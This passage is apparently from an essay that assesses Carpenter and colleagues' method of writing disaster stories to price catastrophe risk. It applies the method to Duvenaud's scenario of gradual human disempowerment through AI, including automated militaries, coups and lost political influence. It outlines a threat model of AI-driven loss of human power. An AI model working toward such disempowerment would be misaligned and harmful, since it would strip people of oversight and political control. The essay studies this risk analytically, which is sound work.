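If underwriters think an imagined cyberattack has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost £50 billion, the attack adds £1 billion a year to the expected loss. If there was a 30% chance that an analyst who doesn't write stories would have thought of it anyway, such analysts will on average leave £0.7 billion a year out of their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues show that writing stories helps most at the beginning, and less as other analysts get better at imagining disasters for themselves. They recommend continuing to write stories as long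 as the expected benefit of another round exceeds its cost.

This result depends on the underwriters' estimates being reasonably good. In the model, errors in the estimated damage average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the choice of stories may be biased, but argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios. Yet biased speculation can be worse than none. Suppose the real expected loss from the cyberattack is £1 billion, and a frightening story leads underwriters to put it at £3 billion. Their estimate is £2 billion too high, while an analyst who had never thought of the attack would count no loss from it and be only £1 billion too low.

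Having different people write the story and estimate its probability should reduce this danger. Underwriters who didn't write the story have less reason to defend it, and Carpenter and colleagues hope they will recognise an alarmist story and give it a low probability. Scoblic and Tetlock's question clusters divide the work in a similar way, but their forecasters answer short questions, while the underwriters read the whole story. Reading it may be enough to raise their estimates, as the sentence about Poland seems to have done for the professional forecasters in Istanbul, who hadn't written it.

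Detail also affects the estimates of damage and probability differently. Insurers need to know where the Atlanta bomb goes off to work out which buildings they would have to pay for. To give a useful probability, they need a broader kind of event, such as a radioactive bomb in any large American city. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much of the story each estimate needs. The agency could ask for the probability before showing anyone the story, and for the damage afterwards. It would also have to avoid counting two stories about the same kind of event as separate risks.

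### Steady drift in a model of sudden losses

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the first term of the equation, the trend, which Carpenter and colleagues deliberately ignore when they estimate risk. In their model, everyone already has the same fixed expectations about slow change, and neither stories nor underwriters alter them.

This is a reasonable simplification for bombs and cyberattacks, but for slow decline the trend is the most important thing to know. Suppose workers' share of income is 50% and falls by an average of half a percentage point a year, with random yearly variation that has a standard deviation of one point. After 25 years the expected share is 37.5%, with a standard deviation of five points, and the chance that it is below 25% is about 0.6%. If the average fall is one point a year, the expected share is 25% and the chance is 50%. The extra half point a year makes a share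 below 25% about 80 times as likely, even though no catastrophe occurs in either case.

Underwriters can price a gradual trend, rather than a single event, when they have enough data. Companies that sell lifetime pensions, for example, use long records of death rates to estimate how quickly those rates are falling. Nobody has comparable records of human influence over governments, and it would be hard to put a monetary value on a lost vote. People might even become richer as they lost influence, leaving no financial loss to insure.

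Forecasters could also look for sudden events within the slow decline, such as a government cancelling an election. The method could handle these better, but the model keeps sudden losses separate from the trend, so it can't show slow change making a catastrophe more likely. Duvenaud expects slow change to have this effect. He thinks people may gradually lose their connection to the state until much of the military is automated, and that a coup or another rapid loss of power will probably follow. If automation raised the chance of a coup from 0.1% to 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years would rise from about 2% to 18%, so underwriters who used today's rate would miss most of the risk.

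Carpenter and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They accept that one disaster can lead to others, cite Kulveit and colleagues on how risks can cascade, and say the model could be modified to include such connections. With those changes, it might be useful for the final stage of a decline like the one Duvenaud describes, but it would still need an estimate of how far the earlier stages had gone.

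### What a story can offer without a number

Stories help people think of causal links, which they can then try to estimate. In one of Duvenaud's stories, most people have lost their jobs and live on a government basic income. They can get more money only by persuading the government to give their group a larger share, so many become full-time activists. Officials can tolerate protests when most people have to be at work in the morning, but not when a third of the population is free to block roads every day. The economy also no longer depends on people moving about freely. The government restricts protest, so the growth in activism contributes to the loss of political freedom.

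Separate estimates for unemployment and civil liberties could easily miss this interaction. Its direction also isn't obvious beforehand, since millions of people with time to organise might win concessions instead. The story doesn't show which outcome is more likely, but if protests become more frequent and governments concede less, that is evidence for Duvenaud's version.

Stories can also show that an obvious warning sign would be misleading. Duvenaud expects the early stages to go well for most people, with cheaper goods, better services and politicians who use AI advisers to represent voters better. An index based on living standards or satisfaction with government would then improve for years while people became easier to ignore. To detect this, the index would also have to test, for example, whether voters can still force a government to do something that it and the largest companies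 oppose.

The story can be unlikely and still serve these uses, but it has to be compared with a second story in which people lose their jobs and keep their power. The best warning signs will come from the first point where the two stories differ. They might first differ in whether the law gives people a share of the automated companies while their votes and work still matter, or leaves them dependent on a payment the government can reduce.
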